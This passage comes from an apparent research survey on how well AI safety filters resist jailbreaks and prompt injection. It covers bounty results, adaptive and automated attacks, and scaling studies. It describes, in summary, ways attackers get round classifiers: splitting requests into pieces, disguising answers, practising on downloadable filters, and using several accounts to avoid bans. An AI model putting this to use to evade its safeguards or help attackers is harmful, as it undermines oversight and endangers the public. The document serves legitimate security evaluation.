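| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced even the fixed attack's success rate. The other two filters reduced it more, but with either one running, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter. PIGuard resisted best, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that any of this resistance would remain if operators tuned the filters to an acceptable false-positive rate.

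All four filters raised the median number of tries the attacker needed, from 13 to between 21 and 46. The medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty, especially for PIGuard. The protected model mattered at least as much as the filter. With GPT-5 Mini instead of Gemini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

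Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges asked people to plant an instruction that an AI agent would follow. Only some of the agents had a defence, and the organisers didn't tell participants which. Together, the participants beat every challenge. The automated search attempted 29 of the challenges and succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because the search had one run at each challenge while up to several hundred people could try it. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

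The competition produced no evidence that the filters helped much against human attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how much practice they had. With GPT-5 as the agent, the success rate rounded to 0.0% both with and without Protect AI's detector. If participants did beat those challenges, as Nasr and colleagues report, the successes were extremely rare.

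None of the four was a large guard model that judges harmful content, like Llama Guard, so the results may not apply to such models. The evidence on larger guards comes from an adaptive conversation attack by Wang and colleagues and a test of layered filters by McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI. In the FAR.AI test, an ordinary attack never got clearly harmful requests past the best pair of prompt and answer filters, which also refused 15% of harmless requests. An attack adapted to the layers succeeded 71% of the time, and one prepared without access to the target succeeded 33% of the time.

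### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Developers can reasonably object that nobody gets unlimited attempts against a live service. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and Hackett and colleagues assumed that the services would not limit queries. A company can restrict how fast a user sends requests, keep its filter's scores secret and close accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. An attacker who learns only that a request failed has much less information than one who sees a confidence score rise or fall after each change.

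The objection is reasonable, but the attacks needed far fewer attempts than "unlimited" suggests. Against the four filters, the median successful search took between 21 and 93 tries, depending on the filter and the protected model, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A company that closed accounts after ten blocked requests would interrupt many of these searches. Someone with a few dozen accounts could still finish one, unless the company noticed that the accounts were connected.

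Limits on attempts also protect better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. To jailbreak a hosted chatbot, an attacker normally has to send each attempt to the company that runs it. Someone planning a prompt injection can practise on a private copy of the system, since Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are free to download. FAR.AI's 33% result suggests that attacks developed on a substitute can work even when the real target uses different filters. The attacker then plants the finished text in a web page or email, and the operator of the real system sees only that message, with no earlier failed attempts to raise suspicion.

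## How much effort a universal jailbreak of a constitutional classifier takes

Constitutional classifiers are guard models too, but breaking them has taken far more work than the few dozen tries that defeated Prompt Guard and PIGuard. People have found universal jailbreaks for several versions, and the person who succeeded typically spent tens of hours on it. Most of the evidence comes from tests that Anthropic designed, paid for and graded, and it covers only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

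### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

The synthetic training examples come from the constitution's lists of forbidden and permitted subjects. Sharma and colleagues use a second model to remove any refusals, and they sometimes alter one example in several ways at once. Some of the attacks that a language model writes for training run over several messages. The harmless training text comes from contractors, not customers' conversations.

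Leaving out the permitted list made the classifiers less robust, even though that list only describes text the filter should allow. This is probably because the developers hold the false-positive rate fixed. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions scores them too high, so the developers must raise the threshold to avoid refusing them, and the higher threshold lets more jailbreaks through.

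In the 2025 design, the classifier that checked prompts also learned to block attempts to set up a code for the answer. The other classifier received only the answer, so it could not interpret code words defined in the prompt.

That second classifier had to judge an answer before the protected model had finished writing it. Each training example carries one label for the whole text, yet a harmful answer often opens with several harmless sentences. During training, the probability of harm at token *t* is

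*p*(*t*) = (1 − *ω*) · *σ*(*z*(*t*)) + *ω* · [the highest *σ*(*z*(*s*)) for any token *s* up to *t*]

where *z* is the classifier's raw score at a token, *σ* converts it into a probability, and *ω* is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learns from its score at every token. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the filter works in use, because it cannot take back a decision to stop an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not train this way from the start because only one token in each example would then have taught the classifier anything, which can make training unstable.

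### The 2024 bounty

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one strategy that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

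A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a checklist of details that unprotected models had given for the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected models' average score. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants, and for most of the programme it let them resubmit once after hearing which of their answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually cites is a cautious figure. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, though nine answered more than six. When the grader required full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic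 still paid $95,000, nearly all for partial successes.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the goal Anthropic had set, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Narrow jailbreaks can have consequences. In June 2026 the US government responded to what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

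Sharma and colleagues partly answer this objection. In the highest-scoring reports, participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader rather than in the classifiers. Some had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had elicited answers so long that they matched the checklist through volume. The researchers think many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest. If so, the grader was too generous, and the classifiers did better than the nine reports imply. Ten different questions could also have produced a different result, since participants succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

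The greater weakness of this test is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The test shows that a very strict filter can withstand 183 people for two months, but it provides little evidence of how well a filter that customers would tolerate would hold up.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against different combinations of defences:

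| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's own refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and the classifier on prompts | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the queries, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. An improved version that refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic did better still on the same queries, but participants had not written them to get past that version.

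Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair, but an attacker would still have received the text. Cunningham and colleagues later found similar faults and concluded that reliable infrastructure is itself a security requirement.

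### A machine-written test and a public challenge

The improved version had to handle ordinary traffic, so its developers set looser thresholds. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The attempts covered ten questions about chemical weapons and used combinations of published jailbreaks, attacks found by Anthropic staff, and changes to the text such as translation. The researchers had discarded any attempts that failed against an unprotected model.

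An attempt counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in the unprotected model's answers and at least two distinct harmful topics. That bar is lower than the bounty's, so the 4.4% includes answers the bounty would have rejected. No single kind of alteration worked on all ten questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled real conversations (0.38%), an increase too small to be statistically significant.

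Anthropic opened a version of this defence to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried it. The company based its main figures on the 339 who got past at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

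Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the approach for some other questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The company had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

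People who failed spent most of the 3,700 hours that produced one universal jailbreak. The winners were a team of two, who could not have spent more than 336 hours between them in a week, even without sleep. The total measures how rarely a large and varied crowd succeeds. An estimate of the danger from one skilled person should use the time that successful participants spent, which is usually much shorter.

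### What changed in 2026

The attacks that got past the 2025 design either split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced that design with what they call an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It judges the prompt first and then keeps judging as the protected model writes. A split request is often easier to recognise once the model starts answering, because the model has to put the pieces together.

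The new classifier used a larger model to read answers than the old design did, so it needed about 50% more computing power. The next version added the first-stage screen, which takes little computing power and uses a model about a third the size of the second-stage one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the screen's referrals to escalating a request to a manager.

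In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. While the protected model processes a token, it produces a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and normally discards them once it has written the answer. The probe takes those lists, *a*(*t*), multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds everything up:

*z*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

During training, the developers average this score over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger the filter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of an open Google model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

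Training the probe raises the same difficulty as training the old classifier on answers, since a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. The developers therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(*z*(*t*)/*τ*), where *z* is now the averaged score and *τ* controls how steeply the weights rise. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so training does not penalise the probe for passing the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. A high score during a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

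When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores it, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges.

Anthropic argues that a probe is also harder to fool than a filter that reads text, because an attacker can shape what the model writes more easily than its internal activity. That may be right, but Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which the attackers were not trying to fool a probe. The probe almost matched the larger of the two separate classifiers on those exchanges but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

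### Thirteen vulnerabilities against one

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each of the four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions. In the table, "compute" is relative to the 2025 design, which is set at 100. The interval is the range of true rates compatible with each count at the 95% level.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Traffic refused | Compute |
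|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large, and the developers could measure it directly. Anthropic puts the final system's compute at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 takes to run. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own rebuild of the 2025 design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

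Whether the final system is harder to break is a statistical question, because the case for it rests on a single vulnerability. Suppose that vulnerabilities turn up independently, at a constant rate of *λ* per million queries. The number that testers find in *Q* million queries then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding exactly *k* is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*λQ*) · (*λQ*)^*k* / *k*!

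The interval leaves out rates so high that testers would find *k* or fewer vulnerabilities less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so low that they would find *k* or more less than 2.5% of the time. For the final system, *k* is 1 and *Q* is 0.198. If the expected number of vulnerabilities were 5.57, the chance of finding one or none would be *e*^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57), which is 2.5%. If it were 0.025, the chance of finding at least one would also be 2.5%. Dividing 0.025 and 5.57 by 0.198 gives a range of 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries. The same calculation for 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries gives 10 to 32 per million.

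The two ranges mostly overlap, and the final system's range extends well above the 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries measured for the old one. Overlap doesn't prove that the systems are equally robust, so a direct comparison is more useful. At the old rate, testers should have found 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. If the systems were equally robust and chance alone split the 14 vulnerabilities between them in proportion to queries, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time.

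The finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system is even weaker. In the campaign against the 2025 design, four attacks got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level. At that rate, testers sending 198,000 queries would find 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

Pooling the three redesigned systems gives a stronger result, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the redesigns had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. Judging prompts and answers together therefore probably helped, but the counts are not enough to rank the three redesigns. At the rates measured so far, Anthropic would need about 1.6 million queries against the final system, eight times as many as it had, before that system's range stopped overlapping the range for the 2025 design.

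The true ranges are probably wider than these calculations suggest, because queries are not independent. A participant who finds one weakness often finds a related one, and a single talented person can determine a campaign's result. The campaigns also differed, because for the last two systems Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and replaced four of the eight questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, and if they did, the redesigned systems improved by more than the counts suggest. But the rate per query falls when participants send many careless queries, even if the filter is no better.

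The time figures have similar problems. Participants reported that the four universal attacks on the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours. The only one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single one, even if every system is equally hard to break.

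The same reasoning applies to the earlier tests. Participants in the 2024 bounty found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 1,280 hours. The public challenge's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well within that range, so the two results are consistent. They don't show that the prototype's very strict thresholds made it harder to break.

Who is attacking may matter more than any of this. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, which the conference abstract of Cunningham and colleagues' paper presents as the production system. Bounty participants had not found them in more than half a million queries.

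### How much ability a disguise costs

The two disguised attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. These drops understate the damage, because the questions are multiple-choice with four options and guessing alone scores about 25%. If the model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives 66% without an attack, 10% under the more damaging one and 32% under the other. The attacks therefore reduced the share of questions the model could answer by about 85% and about half.

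A novice given instructions as unreliable as the model's answers under the first attack would mostly be following guesses. Cunningham and colleagues worry more about the difference between the two attacks, since it suggests that attackers can find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither attack used a disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt, the kind the exchange classifier was mainly meant to catch. The test measures only whether the model picks the right option. Writing out a long procedure in disguise could be harder for the model, or easier if the disguise changes only a few words.

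### An automated attack and the trend in red-teaming time

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers at a cost of about $330 and 660,000 queries. For the classifier that checks GPT-5's prompts, it needed about $210 and 800,000 queries. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded.

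These prices are for accounts exempt from bans and exclude the months of research spent developing the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help, and the institute withheld some details and released no code. The attack also used a jailbreak found by people to get past the protected model's own refusals, which the institute describes as much easier than beating the classifier.

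Both companies have since developed countermeasures, so the prices apply to the defences of the time. But 660,000 queries is about as many as Anthropic's bounty participants sent in their whole campaign against the 2025 design, and the program ran without a skilled operator.

The UK AI Security Institute also times its own staff as they search for universal jailbreaks. That time rose roughly 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart. If the newer system took several hours to jailbreak, the older one must have taken around ten minutes.

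The comparison covers requests about biological misuse and measures how long an expert needs to find a universal attack with which the model usually complies. It is fairly clear that this time has increased, because a 40-fold difference is too large to attribute to one tester's luck. The exact size of the increase is less reliable, since it depends on two systems and on testers who were also improving. Their improvement would make the measured increase smaller than the filters' actual progress.

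Several hours is still much less than the 27 to 100 hours that bounty participants reported for universal attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. The figures cannot be compared directly, because the institute's testers do this full time with tools they have built over two years, and the two groups defined success differently. Davies says his team worked with Anthropic on constitutional classifiers and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and in both cases found attacks, reported them and helped fix them.

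### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in biology. The fast first stage of its filters checks whether a conversation is about biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak.

The terms have changed several times:

- In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered rewards for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent that could answer ten questions.
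- In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that drew answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts.
- In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 but asked only five questions, and limited the test to the desktop version of Codex, the company's programming assistant.
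- In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) replaced this with a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

OpenAI defines success more strictly than Anthropic in one respect. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programmes required a single prompt that worked from a new conversation without triggering moderation, whereas Anthropic accepts a strategy that the attacker may adapt to each question. Reducing the number of questions from ten to five made the task easier, since a prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time.

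OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed the old one, because it valued the findings more as its models improved, or because skilled people wanted more money. These terms include no number of hours or attempts to compare with Anthropic's.

More is known about OpenAI's filters from its work with the UK AI Security Institute. Between May and August 2025 the two teams met about once a week. The institute probed prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again, sometimes on versions OpenAI had set up specially for the tests. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in its products. Across its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

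## Whether larger models and more compute make filters more robust

Universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems take longer to find than they used to, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to scale. Anthropic, for example, changed the size and design of its classifiers at the same time. "Scale" can also mean a larger model, training on more attacks, longer reasoning about each request, or more computing power for the attacker. Researchers have measured all of these, though often on the protected model rather than on a filter.

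### Larger filters and more training on attacks

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreak attempts, but nobody had adapted those attempts to each classifier. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks adapted to each classifier, but on simpler tasks. The team, mostly from FAR.AI, built classifiers from two families of open language models, Pythia (7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They trained each one for a task such as recognising spam or telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For each text, their attack software then searched for a short string that changed the classifier's label when added to the text. They counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand.

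Increasing model size alone made classifiers more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the task closest to content filtering, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The smallest and largest classifiers differed by only about one percentage point in accuracy on ordinary email. This fits Carlini et al.'s argument that accuracy and robustness are separate measures.

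Training on attacks made classifiers of every size more robust. In each round, the researchers attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the altered texts to a growing pool, and retrained on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%, and it fell below 5% with further rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total to reach the same robustness.

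The larger classifiers were more robust when the attack changed after training. When the researchers moved the string a short way back from the end of the text, large classifiers kept most of their protection, while small ones gained much less from their training. When they moved it to the beginning, no classifier at any size resisted the attack well.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after the developer had spent a given amount on this training. The relationship was roughly

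*A* = *k* · *D*^*s*

where *A* is the attacker's compute, *D* is the developer's, and *k* depends on the classifier. The exponent *s* was below 1 for every size they studied, so the attacker gained whenever both sides doubled their spending. Suppose *s* were 0.5, an invented value. A developer who spent 100 times as much would make the attack only 10 times as expensive.

But *k* rose with the size of the classifier. If that continued, a large enough classifier would take more compute to attack than to train. Howe and colleagues offer this as a possibility, since none of their classifiers reached that point.

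Both sides of this comparison differ somewhat from a live filter. The software attacked one text at a time, but a developer trains a filter once to protect against every text, and an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak. The strongest attack also used the classifier's internal calculations, which outsiders can't see in a closed filter.

### More reasoning per request

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helped two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attack. The experiments were on the models themselves rather than a separate filter, and the researchers gave the models no extra training on these attacks.

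The first tests used tasks where failure was easy to define. The model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore one stretch of the text. The attacker filled that stretch with material meant to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. The attack worked more often as the attacker added text. For any fixed amount of text, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also stopped instructions planted in web pages from working in most settings.

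As reasoning increased, the attack's success rate sometimes rose before it fell, because with very little reasoning the model could not carry out the "times seven" instruction at all.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human red-teamers try to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five levels of reasoning, and the red-teamers didn't know which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, so the differences between the middle levels mean little. When the researchers replayed successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

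Extra reasoning did not help in a test closer to ordinary content filtering. An automated attacker had up to 25 tries to get help with each of a set of harmful requests. It succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning, often by rewording the request to remove any sign of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which marked some answers as harmful that OpenAI's rules may have allowed.

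That may be right, but a filter for a broad subject has the same difficulty. A journalist or someone planning a crime could ask how to stay private online, and more reasoning about the question won't reveal which of them is asking.

Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. One prompt of this kind worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for these attacks, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

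*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that extra reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust. It also found that extra reasoning makes a model less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate reasoning, presumably because a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain this pattern. The paper therefore recommends doing some training on attacked data first, which would make each unit of reasoning more effective.

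The effect can be large in a commercial model. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 models, attacks spread over a conversation had a success rate 45 percentage points lower against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning was switched on.

There is much less evidence on whether reasoning makes filters more robust. GuardReasoner, which reasons before it judges, did no better than other guards against the adaptive attack in the test by Wang and colleagues. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute when a filter has to read every message.

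### Attackers more able than their targets

An attacker can gain from a better model as well as from more attempts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training, since many models refuse to help with jailbreaks. Each attacker used methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

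For each target, they fitted a line to the results:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × (the attacker's ability minus the target's)

Here *p* is the attack success rate, and *a* and *b* are constants for that target. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into success rates. An attacker that scores far above its target nearly always succeeds, one that scores far below nearly always fails, and the success rate changes fastest in between. Across the targets, success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the strongest attacker. The attackers' scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics.

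Panfilov and colleagues infer that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that better open models will endanger systems already in use. For the first prediction, they give human attackers a fixed score of 89.8%. Real attackers are harder to score because they practise, share discoveries and use AI tools.

Davies's results seem to conflict with this. In his team's tests, a model's ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (*R*² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues explained 83% of the variation between targets, but only after leaving out four early Llama models. Those four were much harder to break than their scores predicted, apparently because Meta had given them heavy safety training. Later Llama models lost the advantage. The attackers also differed, since Davies's team consists of experts who get through every system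 they test, while the other study used language models that scored lower than the best targets.

Panfilov and colleagues tested no filters. If the pattern applies to filters too, an attacker's model would overtake a filter before overtaking the model the filter protects, because companies usually make the filter smaller. However, the importance of social science suggests that these attacks work partly by persuasion, which should be less effective against a classifier that only returns a score.

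### A hundredfold gap between leading models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 found that leading models from the richest AI companies differed in how hard they were to break. They should have been similarly hard to break if computing power made systems robust. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 common jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, of which they assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The main targets were xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

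The researchers used language models to produce harmful requests for each of five subjects, then reviewed them and settled on 72 per subject. An attack first had to work on half of a sample of 8 requests, then on half of another 24. The researchers tested attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or against their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

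The random search cost about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools would probably have to spend at least $14,200. It infers this minimum statistically from failed attacks. For example, if 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because a rate that low would produce 1,000 straight failures 5% of the time.

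The dollar figures exaggerate the difference in robustness somewhat, because they depend on what each company charges for queries. A model with expensive queries looks better defended even if it is no harder to jailbreak. Even by number of jailbreaks, though, the random attacks were at least 21 times as likely to work on Grok as on the two strongest models, and at least 6 times as likely on Gemini.

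Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for each subject with a method that allows for near-duplicate attacks. The estimate was above $14,200 in every subject for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They then sent every request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked it before the model began to answer. The table shows both measures, with the blocking rates averaged over the study's two sets of requests.

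| Subject | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Claude Fable 5, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% | 100% |
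| Cyberattacks | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Grok and Gemini withstood the random search only in biology, which is also the only subject in which their outer filters blocked most plain requests. The model behind the filter was the same in every subject, so its size can't explain the difference. The companies had evidently concentrated on biology. Grok's filter stopped 39% of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its easiest subject to break, so partial blocking helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol held up in chemistry although its outer filter blocked almost nothing there, so its protection must have come from the model's own refusals or from checks on the answer.

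Grading errors may explain part of the result in biology. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because the same graders found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. But the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, especially in biology.

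The two versions of Grok are further evidence against relying on newer models to be safer. Grok 4.5 eliminated Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks but had about as many jailbreaks or more in the other four subjects. The weaker models did understand what people were asking, since each of the four main models called nearly all the requests harmful when the researchers asked it to rate them.

Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to layered defences that Anthropic had been improving since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025. This is plausible, but the companies don't publish the size of their filters or what they spent on training them, and larger filters may have been part of the improvement. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), a ranking by the security vendor F5, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

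FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A company meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably extract usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. A company that fails lacks defences its competitors already use, but passing does not certify that a model is secure. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard, but *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) still cited version 1.0 in mid-September.

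### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In the same month, Callahan (2026) reported in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks that let GPT-5.6 Sol develop software exploits on its own. The security company Penligent also accepts the finding, but warns that it does not show the model could break into any well-defended business.

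FAR.AI's attacks had earlier also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But the UK institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The results are compatible because FAR.AI and the institute tested in different ways. FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 attacks in advance and excluded any method that learns from the target's responses, giving the institute's own automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, as an example. The institute's experts study a system and change their approach when it blocks them. Zero successes in 1,500 fixed attempts is therefore good evidence that someone using common tricks will fail, but poor evidence about an expert. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed this for other defences.

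Timing may matter too. FAR.AI's results are from the week of July 13, a few days after the July 9 release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing the weakness and testing again, so an attack the institute had already reported might no longer have worked.

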